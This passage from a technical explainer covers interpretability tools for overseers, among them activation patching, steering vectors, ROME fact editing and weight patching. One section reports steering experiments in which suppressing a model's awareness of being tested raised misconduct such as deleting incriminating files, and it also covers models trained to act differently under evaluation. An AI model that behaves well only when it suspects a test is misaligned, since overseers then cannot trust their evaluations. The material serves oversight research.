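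The choice of prompts mattered even more. The main prompts stop immediately after a language tag, where the model has to choose a language, and the average difference in score between Python prompts and the others was about 1.6. On prompts from real programs, the difference was about 0.01, because most of them stopped where the model didn't have to choose a language. No group of components passed the test on those prompts because there was so little difference to trace.

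Metrics can distort the comparison between components. If there are only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was 4. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when a component moves the logit difference past zero, and so the whole effect is attributed to that component.

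Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences, though these can produce false positives. A model running on a corrupted prompt strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model makes it less certain and raises the logit difference. Checking the logit of each answer separately exposes this. In their steering tests, Kumar and colleagues similarly checked whether the most likely token had changed, as well as measuring the score.

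### Findings due to chance

Testing many components produces false positives, just as testing many prompt edits does. If a researcher tests 1,000 attention heads at the 5% level and none has any effect, about 50 will still appear statistically significant.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each head has to pass at 0.005%. This makes real but modest effects hard to detect. Kumar and colleagues, like Ahmad and colleagues, instead limited the expected proportion of false findings among those they accepted. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

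p_k ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

where k is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. All results up to that point count as findings. With 1,000 heads, the top 20 pass if the twentieth p-value is 0.001 or less.

These corrections do not account for general damage. Removing a group of heads may lower accuracy only because removing any group that large would do so. To check this, researchers can remove random groups of the same size, preferably from the same layers. The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If removing the chosen group lowers accuracy more than removing any of 30 random groups, that could still happen by chance about one time in 31, which is too weak a result to survive correction for many tests. Kumar and colleagues used 30 random groups and relied on a t-test, which can give smaller p-values but makes assumptions about how the results vary.

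A search also favours groups that happen to do well on the prompts used to choose them. Li and colleagues selected heads on one batch of prompts and evaluated them on another. For one condition, they also repeated the whole search 99 times with shuffled labels, and the real result had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 repeats.

### Removing one direction

An ablation can fail to remove the information it targets. In the earlier example of a model that holds a statement's truth in both h₁ and h₂, deleting h₂ leaves it readable from h₁. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested for this in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an even or odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the original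 in almost every case.

Removing the single direction reduced accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on parity and on combining permutations. Jiang argues that neither result shows whether the models needed the information, because it was still there after the direction was removed.

For a stronger test, he used a method from earlier work that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes its direction, until no linear probe beats guessing or a limit is reached. On parity and permutations, this cut accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Removing the same number of random directions cut it by at most 4%. So information that had appeared almost irrelevant mattered a great deal.

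The stronger test also has limits. Many searches removed the maximum of 100 directions, out of 128, and some information was still readable. On brackets, removing that many random directions destroyed 31% to 64% of the accuracy, so only smaller removals were informative there. Random directions may also carry less activity than the ones the probes found, which could exaggerate the difference. In one run on parity, removing just 23 directions eliminated all linearly readable information, but the model still solved the task.

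Jiang's argument weakens some null results, though it matters more for diagnosing a behaviour than for repairing it. Removing the capitulation direction from Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable effect on how often the model abandoned right answers, but the same information may have remained elsewhere in its activations. An overseer can still conclude from the null result that this direction is not a useful control. A large drop after removing a direction shows that the model depends on that direction, but not that it depends on the information the probe was trained to detect.

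Denoising and removal can give opposite impressions of the same site. In a 24-layer Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer, restoring all the activity at one position late in the network recovered 97.5% of the gap on parity, but removing any single direction there had almost no effect.

### The dispute over patching a subspace

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a component's activity, or a subspace of several directions, and leave the rest unchanged. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, because its effect passes through a normally dormant pathway.

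A small case shows how. Suppose h₁ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. Another number, h₂, is 0 for every statement, but the model would answer "true" if it ever rose well above 0. A researcher patches the direction that weights the two equally, copying its strength from a true statement into a run on a false one:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
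| False statement, no change | −1 | 0 | None |
| Patch both numbers in full | +1 | 0 | None |
| Patch only the shared direction | 0 | 1 | Changes to "true" |

The patch must raise the sum of the two numbers from −1 to +1, so it adds 1 to each. This gives h₂ a value it never has in normal use. In normal use the model never reads truth from this direction, but a researcher who sees the patch change the answer may conclude that it does.

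Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would consider correct. They attributed the illusions in Makelov's experiments to how his team trained and tested the directions. Their objection has some merit, since a direction found in a real model will usually include a part that later layers ignore, and this doesn't make the whole direction misleading. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues still described Makelov's claim as contested.

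One practical check is to patch a direction and the whole component separately. If only the direction patch changes the answer, a dormant pathway may be the cause, although other activity in the component could also be cancelling the effect when the whole component is patched. It also helps to check whether the patched values fall within the range seen in ordinary runs. An overseer who only wants to change the answer may not mind which pathway does it, but if the model never normally uses that pathway, success on the tested prompts is a poor guide to what the patch will do on others.

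### Heads that mattered on a second task

Li and colleagues ran a well-controlled study of whether attention heads that respond to simple counts of symbols also matter when a model weighs written evidence. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open-weight model, prompts with 200 letters, each either B or C, followed by 50 As and a cue for an answer. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither answer was correct, but the change was an effect they could trace.

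They looked for small sets of heads that scored well on both ablation and patching. The ablation score was the share of the effect that disappeared. The patching score was how closely the patch reproduced the effect in each direction, with a penalty for overshooting, so a patch that moved the preference by 150% of the right amount scored 50%. When all the Bs came first, a single head was enough. Ablating it removed 91% of the effect, while ablating random heads from the same layer removed 2%.

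For the test on written evidence, the researchers took eight heads that they had chosen using only the symbolic prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The model read 16 reports about, for instance, whether an item was open or closed, and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. Some reports used a negative, such as "the item is not closed", so that both words appeared equally often and counting them would not help. The model answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. Ablation lowered its accuracy by these amounts:

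| Eight heads ablated | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen on written reports | 15.2 points |
| Chosen on symbolic prompts | 8.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the 8.2-point fall is about 30% of the accuracy above chance. The researchers used zero ablation, which can cause damage of its own, but they also used it on the random heads. In later runs on three models, accuracy fell by 4.9 to 8.6 points.

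The main experiment lacks the confidence intervals the researchers had planned. It also cannot show whether the eight heads help weigh the evidence or only help produce the words "yes" and "no". Another test suggests that the answer words matter. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect of symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". This may be partly because "cat" and "dog" were harder to trace, since even heads chosen for those words removed only 64%. An overseer who wanted to change how the model weighs evidence would first have to separate these two roles, because editing heads that mainly produce "yes" and "no" would affect the answers to all yes-or-no questions.

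## Steering a model along a direction

Activation patching needs a second run to copy activity from, which is practical in an experiment but not in a deployed system. To steer a model, the operator computes a direction once and adds it to the activations whenever the model runs. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models across languages, traces the approach to work from 2023 that added simple vectors to make models more truthful or less inclined to flatter.

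### Making the direction

The usual steering direction is the difference in means, which also serves as a simple probe. To make a direction for formal tone, an overseer would:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait, such as the same question with a request for a formal answer and with a request for a casual one.
2. Save the model's activations at one layer, as for a probe, and subtract the average for the casual prompts from the average for the formal ones.
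3. Add a multiple of the result to the residual stream at that layer while the model writes new answers.

With n pairs of prompts, the direction v and the steered activations h′ are

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)] and h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α should make the answers more formal and a negative one more casual. The averaging is meant to cancel accidental differences between the prompts, so that only the trait is left.

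Steering works best when the pairs give similar differences. Suppose two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is close to both. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is close to neither. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more effective on datasets where the differences pointed in similar directions and on those where the two sets of activations were better separated. An overseer can check both properties before steering the model.

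Many researchers add the direction at one layer near the middle of the model, but some add it at several layers or all of them. Additions at multiple layers accumulate in the residual stream, so each has to be weaker. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the best strength was 5.0 for a few chosen layers and 0.55 for all layers.

### Choosing the strength

The value of α means little on its own, because doubling v and halving α adds the same vector. Comparing the length of the added vector with the usual length of the activations is more informative. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on testing published with the model. It scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the activations in the middle layer, then steered at 0.1, roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise odd output remained negligible.

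Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. The overseer therefore has to try several strengths, then test the best one on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Checking the effect

Any strong push might change a model's behaviour, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. But a fully random direction is a weak control, because it largely misses the few directions that Shafran and Geva found to affect the output. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made its control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to the behaviour being tested, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." These controls come from the same procedure as the real directions, so they test more strictly whether the meaning of the contrast matters.

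The side effects of steering need separate tests. If an overseer steers a model away from agreeing with users, the test must include questions in which the user is right. Otherwise, a model that contradicts everybody would get full marks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a mild case of overcorrection, found by exaggerating the differences between the model's token scores and those of an earlier model. With the differences exaggerated, some replies to mistaken users opened by offering "a reality check". Anthropic suspects that measures against flattery could make a model rude if taken too far.

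The overseer should also run ordinary tasks at the chosen strength and count the incoherent answers before discarding them. If steering garbles a third of the answers, the rest are no longer a fair sample of what users would receive.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A direction can pass these checks on average and still have the opposite effect on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how far steering shifted the logit difference in favour of the intended answer. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 50% of test prompts shifted away from that answer. In the six datasets that responded best, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 (a shift of 2.12 turns an even choice into an 89% probability of the intended answer), but 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts still shifted away from it. In the six that responded worst, about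 half did.

Rewriting the prompts used to make the direction doesn't seem to solve this. Braun and colleagues compared seven types of prompt. All had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others. The resulting vectors often pointed in noticeably different directions.

The effect of steering depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested 40 datasets and found that those where steering had a large average effect in one model tended to show a large effect in others. The variation in effect from prompt to prompt was also correlated between Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, with coefficients of 0.47 to 0.49. Correlations of this size still allow considerable differences between models, so an overseer has to test a direction again on each one.

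### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt, which mostly works better in recent benchmarks. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several steering methods on simple rules for an answer, such as writing in lower case, using no commas or ending with "Hope this helps!" They made directions by comparing activations on 1,014 questions with and without the written rule, then steered the models on other questions that did not state the rule. Prompting was more successful than every steering method they reported, on all three models.

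These rules are easy to put into words, which favours prompting. The directions were also derived from the effect of the written rule, so steering had to use one fixed vector to reproduce an effect that can vary from question to question. The result is weaker evidence about traits that are hard to describe.

The benchmark also tested how AI agents decide whether to use a tool, ask the user for missing information or decline because no tool is suitable. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than prompting on the initial decision, 42.00% against 40.50%. But it scored only 16.25% on the follow-up, against 24.50% for prompting, so an evaluation of the first turn alone would have ranked steering higher despite its worse result overall. Cai and colleagues also found that steering could substantially reduce performance on the underlying task, and that gains in reasoning did not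 consistently carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Steering does better in some comparisons. In the open-ended tests in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, prompts that included a few examples won most often, but steering at chosen layers came second, ahead of two kinds of further training. For most changes to tone or format, an overseer should still try an instruction first. Steering is more useful when no instruction can make the change, or when the overseer wants to test what an internal state does.

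### Different directions, same behaviour

The second use raises a further problem, because several quite different directions may produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. As in Shafran and Geva's formula, let J be the table of derivatives of the output scores, so that a small push changes them by about αJv. If there is another vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

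J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would serve equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent directions.

Suppose a model's later layers depend on only the first of two activations. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) both raise that activation by 1, so the model gives the same answer in both cases. Yet the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is 1/√26, or about 0.2, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. If adding either vector makes the answers more formal, we cannot tell from the answers which one is the model's direction for formality.

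The argument is exact only if the output responds linearly and v₀ has no effect on the output for any prompt. J changes from one prompt to the next, so a real model may have no such vector. An approximate version is more plausible, because few directions have much effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each direction from 50 pairs of prompts and added random vectors at right angles to it. They then used classifiers to score the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated scores as equivalent if d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors for each trait and model, the average d ranged from 0.06 to 0.19.

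They also compared the difference in means with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds where the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.25. In Llama, the two sentiment directions were largely opposite and still gave similar scores.

The theory allows this, since (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same first coordinate but a cosine similarity of −0.6. However, two directions would also give similar scores if neither had much effect, and these values of d compare steered answers only with each other. The random vectors were also a mild test, because they had a length of only 1. They would turn the direction by 45 degrees if v had the same length, but by less than 6 degrees if v had a length of 10. In another test, with both new and familiar kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness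 on the familiar prompts. The paper attributes this to variable classifier scores, although a wider spread would normally make d smaller.

The raw output scores show that the answers were not identical. Steering Qwen towards truthfulness moved the scores for the next token by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved them by another 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further than adding the perpendicular vector did. However, the replacement changes the activations about √2 times as much, so the perpendicular vector should move the scores only about 71% as far even if the model is equally sensitive to both changes. For Qwen, it moved them 67% to 73% as far. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the theory, namely that classifiers for a trait often cannot distinguish between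 directions that differ geometrically.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering still works for changing behaviour, and that the limit applies to what a direction represents. An overseer who wants more formal answers can use either (1, 0) or (1, 5), though (1, 0) is safer because another task might depend on the second activation.

### Suppressing representations of being tested

The meaning of a direction matters more when a developer uses steering to find out why a model behaves well. A model may behave well in a test partly because it detects the test, and the result is then weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always mention it.

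Anthropic tried to measure how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested influenced its behaviour by suppressing that awareness. Researchers used 100 artificial scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence before an audit. Without steering, Claude mentioned in more than 80% of cases that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved.

The researchers then steered away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of texts, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. Suppressing any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often. Misconduct rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions and was between 0% and 5% for most of the others. Ten random features of the same length reduced the mentions less and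 produced no misconduct.

That is reasonable evidence that the increase did not come from disturbance alone. The control was weaker for the four directions made from pairs of texts, because Anthropic did not match the directions' lengths to those of the random features. It also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without serious loss of coherence.

Anthropic notes that even the steered model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. This comparison is inconclusive, because with 100 scenarios the steered model's observed rate of 8% has a 95% interval of 4% to 15%. The difference was much clearer in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, where suppression raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, while the older model's rate was over 40%. Suppression had no effect on misconduct in a set of scenarios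 about financial crime.

One case suggests that awareness of a test can affect a model's behaviour even when its answer doesn't mention the test. Claude normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, Claude deleted them. But it showed no reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic also cannot rule out that its directions combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, although the texts it used to derive them did not refer to good or bad conduct.

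Anthropic examined 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether the features matter in ordinary runs. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. These features may contribute to misconduct, but they explain little of its variation from one response to the next.

The effect was smaller in Opus 4.6. Of four directions, only suppressing the one that contrasted testing with conversation clearly increased misconduct in automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system instructions. Misconduct stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Suppression did not significantly change performance on biology questions, so there was no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

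Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to assist misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it may do this with real requests too. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests the second interpretation should not be hard to test. A developer could, for example, check whether the same direction is active on known cases of misuse by real users.

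An overseer can infer from these experiments that a model's good conduct in some tests depends partly on internal activity related to being tested, and that those tests need to be more realistic. The misconduct rate under steering is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because it could be too high if steering damages the model's judgement, or too low if some awareness of being tested remains. Anthropic found signs of remaining awareness in the blackmail test, where an activation oracle still reported it in a fairly high share of steered runs. Because some awareness may remain, a misconduct rate that stays at zero under steering does not prove that the model's conduct is independent of the test.

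It would help to try the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can check whether suppression makes such a model behave in tests as it was trained to behave elsewhere.

Testers can also make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that used new methods to make its scenarios realistic. In one evaluation, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. But when testers asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time.

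## Locating the weights behind a behaviour

Steering works only while the operator keeps adding the direction to the activations. A lasting repair requires changing the weights, so an overseer must first find which of a model's millions or billions of weights produce the behaviour, a task researchers call localisation. Activation patching identifies components whose activity affects the behaviour, but a component may only be passing on information that other weights produced.

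Suppose a company trains a base model to obey requests for capital letters. If the prompt contains such a request, x is 1, and otherwise it is 0. An early layer computes h₁ = a·x, a later layer computes h₂ = b·h₁, and the model writes in capitals if h₂ is above 0.5. In the base model, a is 0 and b is 1. Training raises a to 1 and leaves b unchanged. On a prompt that asks for capitals, copying one item from the trained model into the base model has these effects:

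| Item copied | h₁ | h₂ | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Activation h₁ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Activation h₂ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Weight a | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Weight b | 0 | 0 | No |

Copying either activation restores the behaviour, although training changed only the early layer. An overseer could still stop the capitals by setting b to 0, but that would block everything else that passes through the later layer.

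### Causal tracing

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for finding where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt, save its activations and note the probability of "Paris".
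2. Run it again, but add noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" at the input. The noise has three times the standard deviation of those numbers, which is usually enough to disrupt the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with the activations at one token and one layer restored to their clean values, and note how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

Researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map where restoration helps, then average these maps over many facts. A single layer's MLP adds too little to have much effect alone, so they restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the map less precise.

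Meng and colleagues found that restoration helped most near the output, just before the model answers, and in the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). They concluded that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject.

### Editing a fact

The same team used this finding to build an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP as a store of keys and values. A key k is the list of numbers W receives when the model processes a subject, and the value Wk is what W adds to the residual stream.

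To change a fact, ROME takes the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with a matrix that turns k\* into v\*. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give the formula as

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of ordinary text. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It measures how strongly one direction is present in its input and writes a matching amount of another direction.

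Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Any other key k receives a fraction of the same change, equal to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). Suppose k\* is (1, 1) and a common key is (1, 0). Without C, the common key would receive half of the change. If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, because ordinary keys vary more in their first number, the fraction falls to 20%. But the rarer key (0, 1) then receives 80% instead of 50%.

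The formula can damage the model when the denominator is very small, because the change to W is then very large. Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, to say that China is in Antarctica. The size of the change exceeded its normal range by a factor of about a thousand, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had linked such failures to prompts that begin with a one-token subject, as this one did with "China".

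### Tracing as a guide to editing

ROME is based on the assumption that a fact should be edited where tracing finds it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the traced layer hardly predicted which layer gave a successful edit. Part of the explanation is that every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer that never held the fact can still add enough to override it.

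Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Tracing pointed to layer 7 and the software's default was layer 17, but editing either layer gave similar results.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in three prompts about the Eiffel Tower:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
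| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Two prompts about the Space Needle in Seattle gave different layers, 18 and 14. These examples are hand-picked, and an average over many facts could still be stable. But ROME edits one layer, so an overseer who wants to correct a single fact needs to know which layer to edit, and here the layer identified depends on the prompt's wording.

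Tracing has worked better as a rough guide. Park and Jo tested it on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with two ordinary language models of similar size. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the subject's last token in all four models, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

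They then edited 500 facts at once in each diffusion model, using a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, edits at its first token also worked well, and success dropped sharply at positions after the subject. Tracing had therefore identified the best token, but it was less accurate about layers. In both models, editing worked across a broad range of layers, and the best ones overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them.

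A good location did not guarantee a good edit. In the diffusion models, edits worked when the new answer was one token long but became much less reliable for longer answers. The editing method searched for v\* using only a completely blank answer, but these models also pass through stages in which part of the answer is filled in. Including those stages in the search restored much of the lost performance without changing the location of the edit.

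### Successful edits as evidence of location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the overseer has found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. They tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered those heads, which made the model's answers more truthful.

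Wang and Veitch first repeated this experiment and compared the chosen heads with 16 sets of random heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often made no noticeable difference. However, they used the same activations to choose the heads and to estimate the steering directions. A head with a poor probe also gets a poorly estimated direction, so the random heads might have failed because of their directions rather than their locations.

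To remove this problem, they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change, restricted to those heads, to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. They scored the results for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model could avoid false statements by saying very little. Edits to random heads often scored as well as edits to the chosen ones, and both came close to an edit that could change every head.

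Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 are a fair sample, between about 95 and 415 heads in this model would each be enough alone, so it would make little sense to call any one of them the location of truthfulness.

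The study covers one model and one behaviour, and the heads with accurate probes did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. The edits were also trained on hundreds of questions with true and false answers, so they added new information to the model. Their success shows that a head can influence truthfulness, but not that it normally does. The same objection applies to ROME, which searches for a v\* that produces the desired answer. It applies less to activation patching, which copies only activity that the model itself computed.

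Benz and colleagues saw signs that an edited fact can take a different route through the model. Before they edited Musk's birthplace, "South" (as in "South Africa") became GPT2-XL's leading candidate at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the leading candidate from layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have taken the lead at about the same layer as the old one.

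If edits at many different locations would repair a fault, the overseer can choose the one with the fewest side effects, but it is harder to tell which weights produced the fault.

### Weight patching

Comparing two models gives more direct evidence about weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) copies the weights of one component from a further-trained version of a model into the base model, then runs the result on the same prompt. In the capital-letters example, this finds *a* and rules out *b*.

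The components are single MLP neurons and attention heads. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copy all its input and output weights. For a head, they copy the query and output weights but leave out the key and value weights, which several heads share in some models. The method would therefore miss a change that training made to the key or value weights, which could make heads seem less important than neurons.

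They tested the method on instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the trained model's activations with and without the instruction, then measured how closely a model's activations matched it. They used this measure because following such an instruction takes many tokens, which the score for a single token would not measure well. As in activation patching, a component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that copying its weights closes, averaged over prompts.

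For the capitals task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads sharply reduced the model's success, but putting their trained versions into the base model recovered little of it. Putting in the trained versions of the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry what training added, and that the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

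They also traced the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching back to the neurons that supply them. On average, weight patching had found 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model. This supports their account, but some overlap was likely in any case because the tracing relies on the same changes in weights as weight patching.

Testing every neuron exactly on three graphics cards took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient estimate of the kind used for activation patching took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger. Of the 1,000 neurons that the estimate ranked highest, 80% were also in the top 1,000 from exact testing for the smaller model, but only 49% were for the larger.

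Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models with different specialities, taking more of each component from the specialist in which it scored higher. Merging a coding model with an instruction-following one this way gave an average of 37.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for the best rival method. Their method had the best average in three of four combinations.

Weight patching needs two models that differ in the behaviour, so it cannot find the source of a fault that both share. Like activation patching, it can miss components that work only in combination if it copies them one at a time. Similarly, in the experiments, disabling a fairly small group of early neurons made the behaviour collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it. The results cover only six kinds of instruction, because the directions for the others were too weak to use.

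### Weight matrices as sums of simple parts

Weight patching treats neurons and heads as the natural units, but the weights behind a behaviour may be spread over several heads or make up only part of a neuron's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead let the units emerge from the model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

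W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each part works like the matrix that ROME adds. It measures the strength of direction V in the incoming activations and outputs direction U scaled by that strength.

There are infinitely many ways to split any matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ. If the model only receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs just one part of the first split but both parts of the second, so the first split better describes what the matrix does on those inputs.

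Bushnaq and colleagues require a decomposition to have four properties:

- Faithfulness to the parameters: the parts add up to the original weights. A remainder term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Minimality: as few parts as possible are important for any given input.
- Faithfulness to the mechanism: the important parts are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other parts are present.
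- Simplicity: each part contains as little machinery as possible. Rank-one parts are already simple, and a further penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs.

To apply these requirements, a separate network predicts how important each part is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number m:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …, where g ≤ m ≤ 1 for each part

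A part with g = 1 has to stay as it is, while a part with g = 0 can be kept, removed or shrunk by any amount. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions together to keep the output close to the original and the values of g as low as possible.

### Adversarial ablation

The third property is much stricter than requiring that all the unimportant parts can be removed together. Suppose one part raises the score of an answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker requirement, even though removing either one alone would change the score.

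The weaker test would also accept a decomposition that is only a lookup table. It could have a separate part for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and treat all the other parts as unimportant for that text. This would match the model's outputs perfectly without describing how the model works. It would fail the strict test because leaving some of the other parts in place would change the output.

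Nobody can test every combination, so the method has to sample. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a predecessor that chose each m at random and worked on small artificial models. But random choices can miss the damaging combinations. Suppose that, of 20 supposedly unimportant parts, ten raise a score by 1 and ten lower it by 1. Choosing each m uniformly at random between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by only about 1.3, because the changes mostly cancel. Removing only the ten parts that raise the score lowers it by 10. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts the values of m step by step to change the output as much as possible.

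### A decomposed language model

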